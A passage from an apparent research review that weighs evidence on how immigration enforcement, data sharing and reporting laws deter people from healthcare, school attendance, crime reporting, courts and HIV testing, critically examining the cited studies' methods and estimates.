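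That caution is right, partly because enrolment in the two groups was already moving in different directions. In the first half of the year, expansion enrolment rose by 1.9% while the rest fell by 1.3%. If the expansion programmes would otherwise have kept growing, 22,900 is too low. But the largest age group, people aged 26 to 49, had become eligible only in January 2024. Growth in a new programme slows once most of the people who want it have joined, so enrolment may already have been close to its peak.

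Several other things could have reduced enrolment:

- Rising wages may have taken some people over the income limit, though raids that kept people from work would have had the opposite effect.
- Enrolment may dip in the second half of most years. The comparison with the rest of Medi-Cal removes this only if both groups have the same seasonal pattern.
- In May 2025, the governor proposed to stop enrolling undocumented adults from 2026. Some people may have taken this to mean that the programme had already closed, although anyone who understood it had a reason to sign up quickly.
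- Some people left California or the country without being arrested. They would be part of the 22,900, and Vaughan's remark about "fewer people" applies here in full, because these are counts of people and not shares.

The administration was also trying to restrict immigrants' use of benefits more widely. Brookings' *A growing effort to restrict immigrants' access to public benefits* notes that the measures affected many people living in the country lawfully, and citizens in their families. California's own rules for the expansion programmes don't seem to have changed during the period, but people who heard about cuts on the news may not have known that.

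One detail in UCLA LPPI's figures is evidence against fear of arrest as the main cause. Among people aged 26 to 49 in the expansion programmes, enrolment fell by 5.5% for Latinos and by 6.0% for everyone else. Comparing ethnic groups, as Alsan and Yang did, would therefore show no effect. The institute takes the similarity to mean that the decline was broad. That may be so, but ICE's arrests in California heavily affected Latino neighbourhoods and workplaces, so Latinos would probably have been more afraid of them.

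Fear of record sharing could explain the pattern better, since a Medicaid file shows a Filipino or Chinese patient's address just as it shows a Mexican patient's. The proposed enrolment freeze, which was unrelated to ethnicity, could also explain it better. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because news of the Medicaid transfers broke in June, the same month arrests jumped.

Enrolment also kept falling through December, months after the August court order blocking the sharing of California's data. If people were afraid of their data being shared, the order evidently did not reassure enough of them to stop the decline. They may not have heard of it, or they may have thought ICE already had the June data.

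KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping* reported a larger loss over the same six months, almost 100,000 immigrants without legal status. The institute counted only adults in the expansion programmes, which may explain some of the difference. The larger figure is the total loss from all causes, so it does not measure how many people left out of fear.

### Massachusetts and the missing studies

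The 6% fall in Massachusetts's Medicaid membership in the year to October 2025 is much weaker evidence. Christina Severin, who runs a health plan for patients of community clinics, called it "the best leading indicator we have that something is amiss" in the article republished by Health Care For All. The programme covers roughly two million people, so 6% is about 120,000. Some 247,500 non-citizens in the state have limited, emergency-only coverage. For enforcement to explain the whole decline, nearly half of this group would have had to leave in a year. Most of the people who left must have had other reasons, and nobody has published a comparison that would show how many left because of enforcement.

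No study appears to have used a proper comparison group to measure how the 2025 arrests or the Medicaid transfers changed benefit take-up. Economists have begun to study the arrests' effects on work and spending. In *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East (2026) found that fewer likely undocumented people were working in areas where arrests rose a great deal than in areas where they rose less. They estimate that for each person ICE arrested, about six likely undocumented men stopped working out of fear. In *Immigration Enforcement Visibility and Consumer Spending*, De Balanzó, Rodríguez-Planas and Roff (2026) estimate the same surge's effect on what people buy.

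Both studies are about officers making arrests in the community. A man who stays home from a building site is avoiding the officers who might turn up there, regardless of what ICE's databases contain.

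## Natural experiments in schools, courts and crime reporting

Schools take attendance every day, so researchers can compare absences before and after a raid quite precisely. Police and court records are less useful because police can't count crimes that nobody reports, and a court may never learn why someone failed to appear. Most of the research on schools, courts and crime reporting tests the effects of visible enforcement. Studies of Secure Communities test the combined effect of data sharing and a large increase in detentions, because the programme involved both.

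### Absences after raids in the Central Valley

On 7 January 2025, border agents began Operation Return to Sender in California's Central Valley, a farming region with many immigrant workers. The border agency reported 78 arrests in four days and said it had targeted people with criminal records. Other observers described a dragnet that detained roughly 1,000 people in places where immigrant workers gathered.

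Dee (2025), in *Recent immigration raids increased student absences*, examined daily absence counts from five school districts in the area. He used the two previous school years to estimate each district's normal absences for each month and day of the week. Absences followed the usual pattern in the autumn but were 22% higher than expected after the raids began. They were about as high in February, weeks after the operation, as in January.

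Absences rose most among the youngest children, by 35% in pre-kindergarten, 31% from kindergarten to grade 5 (roughly ages 5 to 10), 18% in grades 6 to 8 and 8% in high school. Dee suggests that undocumented parents worry most about separation from small children, and that children who live with undocumented immigrants tend to be younger. Small children also need someone to take them to school, which puts a parent at risk of meeting an officer, whereas teenagers can go alone.

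The United States also had a severe flu season that winter, which Dee's adjustment for a normal January would not remove. President Trump also took office on 20 January and dropped the policy that discouraged immigration arrests at schools. As a check, Dee applied the same method to a district more than 200 miles away and found a rise of about 6%, which could be due to chance. If flu and national news caused a 6% rise everywhere, the raids added about 15%. But the estimate for the distant district is imprecise, and the true rise there could have been anywhere from zero to about 17%.

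Dee also estimates that pupils in the four-county region missed over 725,000 days of school because of the raids. He reaches that figure by assuming that the five districts were typical of the region and that the effect lasted half a school year, though his data end in February.

### Foreign-born pupils in one city

Camp, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement Actions and Empty Desks*, used records on individual pupils in a north-eastern US city, which they call Liberty City to protect its residents. They compared absences among pupils born abroad and pupils born in the US, before and after Trump's inauguration. The daily chance of absence among foreign-born pupils rose by about 2 percentage points relative to US-born pupils, an increase of roughly a third.

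Very different behaviour can produce the same average. Over 100 school days, the average absence rate among vulnerable pupils is 5% whether 5% of them stay at home every day or all of them stay at home on five days. Camp and colleagues could tell these patterns apart because the school district kept a log of immigration arrests and sightings in the city. Most of the increase in absences came on ordinary days, with a modest further rise on the day of an enforcement action and the day after.

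In 2024, the district had explicitly barred staff from sharing undocumented pupils' information with federal agencies. The police chief had said publicly that his officers served residents, not the immigration authorities. Absences still rose, so fear of officers is a more likely cause than fear of the school's files. However, Camp and colleagues did not compare the city with a similar one that had made no such promises, where absences might have risen more.

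Their result depends heavily on the comparison with US-born pupils. Between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, the absence rate rose only from 8.9% to 9.3% among foreign-born pupils, while it fell from 11.3% to 9.7% among US-born pupils. Camp and colleagues write that foreign-born pupils drove almost all of the convergence, but by these figures most of it came from better attendance among US-born pupils. The estimate is right if foreign-born pupils' attendance would otherwise have improved as much, which is plausible because attendance in the two groups had previously followed similar seasonal patterns.

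The effect grew with age in Liberty City but shrank with age in the Central Valley. Camp and colleagues suggest that older pupils make more of their own decisions about attendance. The studies also counted different children. A US-born five-year-old whose undocumented mother kept her at home would add to the absences in Dee's data but would be in Camp and colleagues' comparison group.

Elsewhere, the sharpest drops have come after officers arrived. More than 30,000 pupils missed school in Charlotte, North Carolina, on 17 November 2025, two days after masked Border Patrol agents reached the city. That was three times as many as on the previous Monday, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Studies Show How Students Are Affected by Immigration Crackdowns*.

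In a large Florida county, by contrast, absences barely changed in spring 2025, although arrest rates in the state had tripled. Figlio and Ozek (2025) found that test scores there fell among Spanish-speaking pupils, including those born in the US, but by less than one percentile on average. A district that monitored only attendance would have missed this decline. The county has a smaller Hispanic share than the Central Valley districts, and its families faced a general increase in arrests rather than a sudden local raid.

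### Falling enrolment

A child who disappears from a school's roll may have stopped going to school or moved. *Vanished Classmates* (2019), by Dee and Mark Murphy, reports that Hispanic enrolment fell by 10% within two years in counties whose police signed agreements to help ICE enforce immigration law. The agreements signed before 2012 displaced more than 300,000 pupils. The losses were mostly in elementary schools, and non-Hispanic enrolment didn't change.

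That result is good evidence that families reacted to the agreements, but "displaced" is the right word because many of these children presumably went to school in another county or country. Moving disrupts a child's education, but that is a different harm from not attending school. An evaluator who counted all 300,000 as avoiding school would overstate avoidance.

The same problem affects the 2025–26 figures. ABC News reported that Los Angeles schools began the year with over 16,000 fewer pupils. The district has more than 400,000, and its enrolment had been falling for two decades. *Maryland Hispanic student enrollment declines amid immigration fears* (Hammann, 2026) reports that Hispanic enrolment in Maryland fell after growing by an average of 4.7% a year. Much of that growth probably came from new arrivals, so a drop in immigration could have ended it without any family avoiding school.

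In Minnesota, Sahan Journal found a decline after Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration operation in the winter of 2025–26, but noted that some pupils might return in the autumn. In Liberty City, Camp and colleagues found no notable change in how many pupils left the district, although they warn that families may wait until the end of a school year to move.

None of these studies isolates the effect of feeding school records into an enforcement model. Before the news broke in November 2020, families in Pasco County couldn't have reacted to the sheriff's use of school data. A researcher could compare attendance before and after that date, but the pandemic had already disrupted attendance that year.

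### Fewer reports or fewer crimes

In 2017, Houston's police chief announced that Hispanic residents had reported about 43% fewer rapes in the first three months of the year than in the same months of 2016. He blamed fear of deportation. Police figures alone couldn't rule out the possibility that fewer rapes had occurred.

Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, used the National Crime Victimization Survey to measure crimes and reports to the police separately. Each year, the survey's interviewers ask roughly 240,000 people whether they have been victims of a crime in the past six months and, if so, whether they told the police. Gonçalves and colleagues compared Hispanic people in counties that joined Secure Communities early with Hispanic people in the last 25% of counties to join.

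The table applies their estimates to 100,000 Hispanic people over one month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes against them | 900 | 1,050 |
| Share reported to the police | 33% | 24% |
| Implied number of reports | 297 | 252 |

Crime against Hispanic people rose by 16% while reporting fell by almost 30%. Gonçalves and colleagues found no change in the rate of reported crime, so a police chief looking at that rate would not have noticed the rise. The table instead implies that the rate fell by about 15%. Sampling error may explain the difference.

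Victims became much less likely to report property crimes, but reports of violence did not fall significantly. This fits the rule *b* > *p* × *L*, since someone whose bicycle has been stolen gains less from calling the police than someone being attacked.

Reporting a crime did not put a victim's fingerprints into the system, but many people still believed calling the police was dangerous. In a 2012 survey that Gonçalves and colleagues cite, 44% of Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because officers might ask about their own or other people's immigration status. Even among US-born Latinos, 28% said this.

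Frightened people might also have stopped answering the survey. Gonçalves and colleagues found no significant drop in response rates, even in heavily Hispanic areas. In the worst case, missing respondents would explain 26% of the rise in crime and people who no longer called themselves Hispanic another 20%, leaving more than half unexplained.

The estimate for violent crime is much less certain. Gonçalves and colleagues put the rise at 15%, which could be due to chance. They also cite a study by Eric Baumer and Min Xie that applied a different method to the same survey and found an 86% rise in violence against Latinos.

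The Center for Immigration Studies' *Are Immigrants Less Willing to Report Crime?* uses the same survey but reaches the opposite conclusion, finding no sign that immigrants are more reluctant to report crimes, either generally or in regions where local authorities routinely cooperate with ICE. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *When immigrants are and aren't afraid of reporting crime* also finds that immigrants overall report at about the same rate as people born in the US. Both findings are compatible with a chilling effect, because immigrants could report as often as everyone else and still have reported more often before the policy. The before-and-after comparison is therefore better evidence.

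### The reverse test in Dallas

If stricter immigration enforcement deters victims from reporting crimes, relaxing it should lead some of them to report again. Jácome (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting*, tested this in Dallas after the Priority Enforcement Program replaced Secure Communities in July 2015. Under the new programme, ICE stopped asking jails to hand over people whose only offence was against immigration law and focused on those convicted of serious crimes.

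Dallas police recorded the ethnicity of people who reported crimes. Jácome compared Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents of the same neighbourhoods and found that the number of serious crimes reported by Hispanic residents rose by about 4%, or some 1,200 extra reports over a year and a half.

She had no victim survey for Dallas, so she had to rule out a rise in crime by other means. The new programme made serious crime no less risky for immigrants, because ICE still sought to detain people convicted of it. The Hispanic share of suspects and arrests stayed roughly constant, and neither census nor school data showed a sudden influx of Hispanic residents. More reporting should also have discouraged offenders, which would make the 4% too low. Still, these checks could have missed a small rise in crimes against Hispanic residents.

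Under the new programme, jails still sent fingerprints to the immigration authorities, but a minor arrest was less likely to lead to deportation. People seem to have responded more to the likely consequences of a match than to the matching itself, as with food stamps in the sanctuary cities Alsan and Yang studied.

### How silence can raise offending

Immigration enforcement is meant to reduce crime by removing offenders and deterring others. But the police depend on victims to tell them about crimes, so enforcement that frightens victims can make offending safer. In a simplified version of the model that Gonçalves and colleagues use, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against an expected cost of

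*s* × *a* × (*x* + *d* × *D*).

Here *s* is the share of victims who report, *a* is the chance of arrest after a report, and *x* is the cost of the sentence. *d* is the chance that an arrested offender ends up with the immigration authorities, and *D* is the cost of deportation. Tougher enforcement raises *d* but lowers *s*.

Suppose a sentence costs an offender $10,000, deportation costs $50,000, and one report in ten leads to an arrest. At first, 33% of victims report, and *d*, the chance that an arrested immigrant is deported, is 10%. An immigrant burglar who could be deported expects to lose $495, and a citizen burglar expects to lose $330. Then enforcement raises *d* to 30%, and reporting falls to 24%. The immigrant's expected loss rises to $600, which is a stronger deterrent, but the citizen's falls to $240, which encourages burglary.

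Arrest records from 75 cities fit this prediction. In the most Hispanic neighbourhoods, the Hispanic share of people arrested fell by 1.5 percentage points, from 54%. Secure Communities had also reduced immigrants' employment and wages, but if poverty had driven the extra crime, the Hispanic share should have risen. Crime also increased more in places where reporting fell further. Non-Hispanic people in heavily Hispanic areas suffered too, presumably because burglars choose neighbourhoods where fewer crimes are reported, regardless of each household's ethnicity.

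The later version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), estimates that each 10% fall in reporting leads to 7.9% more offending. The 2024 draft's figures imply a smaller effect, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Among Hispanic and non-Hispanic people combined, the estimated rise in crime was about 3%, which could be due to chance. Gonçalves and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 3.3%. The drop in reporting alone should have produced a larger rise in crime than they found, so Secure Communities may well have deterred some offenders, but too few to make the public noticeably safer.

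Underreporting may have caused similar harm at work. EconoFact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025) notes that researchers have linked Secure Communities to fewer safety complaints to government regulators and more injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers.

### Arrests at state courthouses

A woman who wants a protective order against a violent partner usually has to go to court, at a time and place listed on a court calendar. ICE made many more arrests at state courthouses after Trump first took office in 2017. The Immigrant Defense Project, a New York advocacy group, received 144 reports of arrests or attempted arrests at the state's courts that year, up from 11 in 2016.

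The group surveyed 225 lawyers and advocates in New York in June 2017. Three-quarters said clients had expressed fear of going to court because of ICE, and 29% had worked with someone who failed to appear for that reason. These are shares of respondents, not clients, so a lawyer with 200 clients would count towards the 29% even if only one had failed to appear for that reason.

In a national survey in the American Civil Liberties Union's report *Freezing Out Justice* (2018), 54% of participating judges said that an immigrant victim's fear of coming to court had interrupted cases. Judges can see that a witness is absent, but they usually have to rely on someone else's account of why. People who have seen the problem are also more likely to answer such a survey.

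Denver's city attorney said in 2017 that four women had dropped domestic violence cases after a video showed ICE officers waiting in a courthouse. The account is specific and believable, and it ties the withdrawals to officers people could see, but it can't show how many others stayed away or never filed.

This evidence makes it very likely that courthouse arrests kept some victims and witnesses away, but it doesn't provide a causal estimate of how many. Like a fall in police reports, a fall in protective order requests could mean less violence rather than fewer victims seeking help. A good study would need both a victim survey and filings from places where the rules on courthouse arrests changed at different times. For instance, a federal judge barred ICE from making civil arrests at Massachusetts courthouses in June 2019, and an appeals court lifted the order in September 2020. The pandemic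 closed most courtrooms for much of that period, which leaves about nine months of useful data.

The government argues that arrests are safer in courthouses because visitors have gone through security screening. It also says that officers have to make arrests there when local jails refuse to hand people over. Neither argument addresses the concern about victims, but if the second is right, a sanctuary policy at the jail could move some arrests to the court.

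### Arrests at immigration courts

In May 2025, ICE began arresting large numbers of people at immigration courts, often as they left a hearing. In many cases, the government's lawyer had just asked the judge to dismiss the person's deportation case. A dismissal allowed ICE to try to deport the person through a faster process with no hearing before a judge. A federal judge blocked the courthouse arrests in northern California in December 2025, but arrests elsewhere continued into 2026.

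Missing court is especially harmful in immigration cases. If someone misses a hearing after proper notice and the government proves that they are deportable, the judge must order their removal. They can ask to reopen the case within 180 days if exceptional circumstances, such as a serious illness, kept them away. Otherwise, they may lose access for ten years to several other ways of staying in the country.

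Avoiding a clinic keeps a new address out of its files, but avoiding immigration court offers no such protection, because the government is the other party to the case and already has the person's address and hearing date. A removal order also gives ICE a stronger reason to look for them. Skipping the hearing may reduce the chance of arrest that morning but raise it over the following years, so *p* depends on how far ahead the person looks.

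These arrests are a visible form of enforcement, and officers need only a list of hearings to know where someone will be. The evidence on missed hearings does not isolate the effect of an enforcement model or of court records feeding one.

The rate of missed hearings is also hard to measure fairly. Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer showed in *Measuring In Absentia Removal in Immigration Court* (2020) that the government's usual rate leaves out people who are attending hearings in open cases. When they included those people, 83% of immigrants outside detention had attended every hearing between 2008 and 2018. Since May 2025, dismissals and detentions have removed many people who did attend from the ordinary court process. That could raise the share of remaining cases that end in a missed hearing, even if no more people stay away out of fear.

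## What reporting laws did to maternity and HIV care

Laws that require doctors to report patients make it easier to study fear of records. The laws take effect on known dates, and officers rarely wait outside the clinic, so a patient who stays away is more likely to be avoiding the record. Researchers have studied such laws for drug use in pregnancy and for HIV. Neither group of studies tests an enforcement model, and the pregnancy studies often cannot separate the effect of the record from the effect of a penalty.

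Twenty-four US states and Washington, DC, deal with drug use in pregnancy under child welfare law, and a similar number require healthcare providers to report it, according to *Addressing the needs of infants with prenatal substance exposure*.

### Appointments planned around drug tests

Stone (2015), in *Pregnant women and substance use*, interviewed 30 women in a Midwestern city who had recently been pregnant and had used alcohol, tobacco or other drugs. Twenty-two had been afraid that doctors or the authorities would identify them as drug users. Of these, 12 avoided medical care in some way, though many still got some care. Some used a calendar to work out how long a drug would show up in their urine and booked appointments for when they would test clean. One woman skipped visits and spaced them out but never stopped going, because she thought stopping would also bring in child protective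 services. Another had no prenatal care at all for her third child.

The mothers Fong interviewed in Providence mostly kept their appointments but said less. That works less well for a woman who uses drugs, because a urine test can reveal what she doesn't tell the nurse. This may explain why more of the women Stone interviewed changed when or whether they went. Six of the 22 instead told their doctors about their drug use. One regretted it because she felt her honesty had let the hospital keep her son in the nursery longer.

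The women who weren't afraid had mostly used only legal substances. They knew that alcohol and tobacco could harm the baby but didn't expect to lose a child over them, which suggests that the others feared the legal consequences and not just a doctor's disapproval. But women who use drugs also miss prenatal care for reasons other than the law. Some have no insurance or transport, and some dread hearing that they have already harmed the baby.

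### Tennessee's fetal assault law

In April 2014, Tennessee became the first US state to pass a law making drug use in pregnancy a crime in itself. Prosecutors could charge a woman with assault if her illegal use of a narcotic left her baby addicted or harmed. She could defend herself by completing a treatment programme. The law expired in mid-2016. Bach's *Study of TN-ST 39-13-107 Prosecutions, 2014-2016* documents at least 119 prosecutions, concentrated in the north-east of the state and in Shelby County, which includes Memphis.

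Supporters said the law would protect babies and push mothers into treatment. Stone reports that journalists who contacted every treatment programme on a state list found only five that took both pregnant women and Medicaid, with fewer than 50 free beds between them. WGBH's *In Tennessee, Giving Birth to a Drug-Dependent Baby Can Be a Crime* (2015) describes a mother who reached hospital ten minutes before giving birth. Her son had withdrawal symptoms, and the state put him and her older children in foster care. She then entered treatment, so a supporter could argue that the law worked in her case, but she had gone without medical help for nearly all of her labour.

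In *State-Created Fetal Harm* (2021), Boone and McMichael compared changes in Tennessee's counties with changes in the rest of the country, using 2005–2017 records of all US births, infant deaths and stillbirths after 20 weeks. While the law was in force, the share of mothers who received any prenatal care fell by 6.2 percentage points, from about 94%. Deaths in the first four weeks of life rose by 0.7 per 1,000 births and stillbirths by 0.2 per 1,000. They estimated that the law caused about 60 newborn deaths and 20 stillbirths in 2015 alone. They found similar results when they compared Tennessee with neighbouring states alone, or with a weighted mix of states chosen to match its earlier trends.

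There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects, which would be damning for a law meant to protect babies. A fall of 6.2 percentage points would mean that about 5,400 more women went without any prenatal care in 2015. National surveys have found that 5% to 8% of pregnant women recently used illegal drugs, according to Stone and *Association of State Child Abuse Policies and Mandated Reporting Policies*. That would be roughly 4,400 to 7,000 of the women who gave birth in Tennessee that year. Surveys miss some drug users, but the law covered only narcotics, and to produce such a fall, most drug users would have had to give up prenatal care completely. If the lost care caused all 60 newborn deaths, it killed about 11 in every 1,000 of these women's babies, while only about 4 in 1,000 American babies die in their first four weeks from all causes.

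The gap in prenatal care also grew to 10.2 points after the law expired. Boone and McMichael suggest that women had lost trust in doctors and the courts. That is possible, but fear of a law should fade after it expires, and a change in how hospitals filled in birth certificates could produce the same pattern. A reporting change could also explain the stillbirth figures. *Changes in state-level definitions of fetal death* found such a large rise in Tennessee's recorded fetal deaths after a reporting change that it repeated its analysis without the state. Blaming the 2014 law for extra stillbirths requires ruling out that change as the cause.

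Boone and McMichael also had only one state with such a law, so anything else that happened in Tennessee then could have affected their results. They used a 90% threshold for statistical significance, which is looser than the usual 95%. The law probably did deter some women, as doctors in the state said at the time, but 5,400 a year is hard to believe. Comparing Shelby County and the north-east with parts of Tennessee that had few prosecutions would help check this.

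### Penalties and reporting compared

In *Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use*, Faherty, Kranz and colleagues (2019) came closer to separating the effect of the record from that of the penalty. They studied nearly 4.6 million births in eight states between 2003 and 2014. They called a policy punitive if it treated drug use in pregnancy as a crime, as child abuse or neglect, or as grounds for detaining a woman for treatment. They looked separately at laws requiring professionals to report suspected drug use.

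The study measured rates of neonatal abstinence syndrome, the withdrawal symptoms babies can have after exposure to opioids in the womb. After adjustment, there were 46 cases per 10,000 births in states without a punitive policy, 57 in the first full year after a state adopted one, and 60 in later years. Reporting laws had no statistically significant link to the syndrome.

This suggests that penalties matter more than reporting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate for reporting laws in force for more than a year ranged from 4% lower odds of the syndrome to 34% higher odds. The top of that range is about the same as the estimated effect of punitive policies, so reporting laws may also do harm that the study was too small to detect.

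Rates of neonatal abstinence syndrome are also an ambiguous measure, because a punitive law may lead hospitals to test and diagnose more babies. Treatment can raise the number of cases too, since a baby whose mother takes prescribed methadone can have withdrawal symptoms. Faherty and colleagues found 38% higher odds of the syndrome in counties that had a treatment programme for pregnant women, perhaps for this reason or because programmes open where the need is greatest.

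The result for punitive policies also depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the study had 53 cases of newborn withdrawal per 10,000 births without a punitive policy and only 22 in the first full year with one. The policies presumably began in places or years with few cases, which the analysis has to correct for. It's safer to conclude that punitive policies didn't reduce newborn withdrawal than that they raised it by a quarter or more.

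Atkins and Durrance (2020), in *State Policies That Treat Prenatal Substance Use As Child Abuse Or Neglect*, also found no reduction, but they found that fewer pregnant women entered drug treatment and that healthcare providers referred a smaller share of them to it. The fall in referrals suggests that doctors, as well as patients, may have changed their behaviour. A doctor who doesn't want to get a patient into trouble may avoid writing down that she needs treatment.

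Women had some reason to be afraid. Maclean, Witman and colleagues (2022) found in *Prenatal Substance Use Policies and Infant Maltreatment Reports* that substantiated reports of infant maltreatment rose a great deal after states adopted punitive policies, while unsubstantiated reports didn't change. Part of the increase may come from how the laws define abuse, since counting drug use in pregnancy as abuse makes abuse easier to substantiate. That makes little difference to the mother, who may lose her child if a report is substantiated.

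In Alabama, most of the documented pregnancy-related arrests were for exposing a fetus to drugs, under a law originally aimed at home methamphetamine labs. Riley, Jahn and Wallace (2026), in *County-Level Pregnancy Criminalization Rates and Prenatal Care Initiation and Utilization in Alabama*, compared 474,232 births in the state between 2014 and 2022 with records of 447 such arrests. Women in the counties with the highest arrest rates were 11% more likely to start prenatal care in the last three months of pregnancy, or get none, than women in counties with no documented arrests. About 8% of all the women started that late or got no care, so the difference was just under one percentage point.

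That is much smaller than the estimate for Tennessee, although Alabama had more known arrests relative to births. The comparison may understate the effect of fear, because women in counties without arrests lived under the same law. But fear does not explain the pattern well. Black women in high-arrest counties were no more likely to start care late, and they were slightly less likely to get too little care. Among Latina women, the link shrank or disappeared after also adjusting for the size of each county's Latino population. Riley and colleagues tested the effect of arrests, not of a reporting rule, and women may have heard about the arrests from friends or the local news.

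### Names on the HIV register

American health departments had long received the names of people with AIDS, but many states did not at first collect the names of people who had HIV but were not yet ill. By 1994, 25 states collected those names, according to *Late HIV Diagnosis and Determinants of Progression to AIDS or Death*, and the rest followed over the next decade and a half. The names went to health officials, not the police. Opponents warned that people would stop getting tested.

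Laws requiring HIV cases to be reported by name mostly did not deter people from getting tested. Nakashima and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of HIV Reporting by Name on Use of HIV Testing*, counted tests at publicly funded sites in six states before and after each began collecting names. Testing rose in four states. It fell in Louisiana and Michigan, but by no more than earlier trends would have predicted. The results varied somewhat by group. Gay and bisexual men had slightly fewer tests after name reporting began in Louisiana and Tennessee, and testing among people who injected drugs fell in three states and rose in three.

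Hecht and colleagues (2000), in *Does HIV Reporting by Name Deter Testing?*, surveyed people at high risk of HIV in several states and found that most couldn't say what their own state's policy on name reporting was. Very few of those who had never been tested gave name reporting as their main reason, while far more were afraid of finding out that they had HIV. A rule that few people know about can't deter many, so the lack of a fall in testing doesn't show what would happen if the rule became notorious.

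Ending anonymous testing seems to have mattered more. People who test anonymously get a number instead of giving their name. North Carolina ended this option in most of its counties in September 1991. Irva Hertz-Picciotto and colleagues reported in 1996 that testing then rose by 64% in counties that kept anonymous tests and by 44% in those that lost them. If testing would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups, the counties that lost anonymous tests carried out about 12% fewer tests than they would have if they had kept them. However, demand for tests jumped after the basketball star Magic Johnson announced in November 1991 that he had HIV, and it may have jumped more in the cities regardless of the rules on names.

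Anonymous testing may also bring people into care sooner. In *Multistate Evaluation of Anonymous HIV Testing and Access to Medical Care*, Bindman and colleagues (1998) studied people who had recently developed AIDS. Those who had tested anonymously had spent an average of 918 days in HIV care before developing AIDS, compared with 531 days for those who had given their names. Counting tests alone would not have revealed this difference of more than a year. However, the people who chose anonymous tests may simply have been more careful about their health.

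### Prosecution after a positive test

Canada and many US states have prosecuted people with HIV for not telling a sexual partner they had it. People can generally be convicted only if they knew they were infected, so a positive test creates both a medical record and a legal risk. In theory, this should deter people from testing more than a confidential register does.

The evidence of an effect on testing is thin. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* found no statistically significant change in HIV tests or diagnoses after publicity about a prosecution in Ottawa, where people could get tested anonymously. According to the study, its figures can't show whether the number of people with undiagnosed HIV rose or fell.

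In *Prosecution of non-disclosure of HIV status* (2018), researchers asked HIV-negative men in Toronto who had sex with men whether worry about prosecution affected their decisions about testing. Of the 124 who answered, 9 said it made them less likely to test, 90 said it made no difference, and 25 said it made them more likely. Some of the 25 may have wanted to know their status so they could stay within the law.

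*The impact of criminalization of HIV non-disclosure on the healthcare engagement*, a review of 16 Canadian studies, reports that women with HIV, healthcare providers and others who work with patients said in interviews that they thought criminal law discouraged testing. But the women with HIV had already been tested, so these interviews can't show how many other people the law kept from getting tested.

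### Tracing clusters through viral genes

When someone with HIV starts treatment, a laboratory often reads part of the virus's genetic code to see which drugs will work. US health departments receive these sequences and use software to look for groups of people with very similar viruses, a sign that HIV is spreading quickly among them. They can then offer those people and their contacts testing and treatment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has required the departments it funds to do this since 2018, and nobody asks the patients for specific consent.

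Cluster tracing resembles an enforcement model more than the other practices in this section do, because software links people through records made for their care. But its official purpose is to help those people, and the makers of NarxCare say the same of their scores. *Health policy counterpublics* describes advocates' fears that police or prosecutors could get the data. Similar viruses don't prove who infected whom, but someone facing a charge might reasonably worry that a jury would treat the similarity as proof.

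In *Impact of Disclosing to Patients the Use of Antiretroviral Resistance Testing Results*, Sugarman, Bollinger and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to learning about this use of their results. They asked participants in two online surveys to imagine that they had HIV and that a doctor recommended the resistance test. They told a randomly chosen half that the doctor explained the reporting. The others first said whether they would take the test, then learned about the reporting from a media story and answered again. The table shows the share willing to take the test.

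| | Not told | Told by the doctor | Found out from the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who have sex with men | 92% | 83% | 68% |
| Transgender women and other transfeminine people | 90% | 81% | 68% |

Telling the men about the reporting lowered their willingness by about 10 points, while letting them find out later lowered it by about 24. By these figures, secrecy leaves more patients willing only if fewer than about 40% ever find out. A health department that expects press coverage would do better to have doctors explain the reporting at the start.

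The men were answering about an imagined visit, and only 12% of them had HIV, though those who did answered much like the others. Real patients might worry more about their treatment than about a register, or they might have more to fear from a prosecutor. *More evidence is needed to improve molecular HIV surveillance* (2025) argues that researchers still know too little about the practice.

### Why mothers had more to fear

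Under the rule *b* > *p* × *L*, the two cases differ most obviously in *L*. A pregnant woman could lose her newborn and her older children, and in Tennessee she could go to jail, whereas a person on an HIV register got a call from a health worker. Faherty and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since they found a link with punitive policies but no clear link with reporting alone. The findings from sanctuary cities and Dallas also fit, since the consequences of a match seemed to matter most there.

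People could also take an anonymous HIV test and put off giving a name until they needed treatment. *Hybrid STTR intervention for heterosexuals using anonymous HIV testing* notes earlier findings that many people who seek anonymous tests would otherwise avoid testing. A woman giving birth in hospital has no comparable option. Even if she times her prenatal visits to avoid detection, her newborn's first stools can show drug use from a month or more earlier.

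The value of treatment differed too, and it changed over time. Early in the epidemic, people saw little personal benefit in learning that they had HIV, according to *Routine feedback of test results to participants in clinic- and survey-based surveillance*. Combination drugs that could keep them alive arrived in 1996, which greatly raised *b*. In a state that began collecting names after that, testing could have risen even if the policy frightened some people. Prenatal care was valuable throughout, but a woman who wanted help with an addiction often couldn't find a programme that would take her.

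Trust probably also mattered, though these studies measured it least. Health officials ran the HIV registers, and their work depended on keeping names confidential. In maternity care, the doctor or nurse treating a woman might also report her.

Some of the contrast may come from what the studies measured. The pregnancy studies looked at the timing of care and at babies' health, while most of the HIV studies counted tests, and that count can return to normal while people are still waiting longer to be tested. Suppose 1,000 people a year come to need an HIV test, and fear makes 200 of them wait three years. A clinic does 800 tests a year for the first three years, then returns to 1,000 as those who waited begin to come in, but 600 people are still putting off a test at any time. Tracking late diagnoses would reveal the delay. *Late HIV Diagnosis* defines a late diagnosis as AIDS within 12 months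 of the first positive HIV test.

When a pregnant woman avoids prenatal care, her baby may suffer more than she does. Prenatal clinics test for syphilis, which can kill or disable a baby if the mother isn't treated in time. Participants in *Gaps in the congenital syphilis prevention cascade*, a study in Kern County, California, said that fear of punishment kept many pregnant women who used drugs away from prenatal care.

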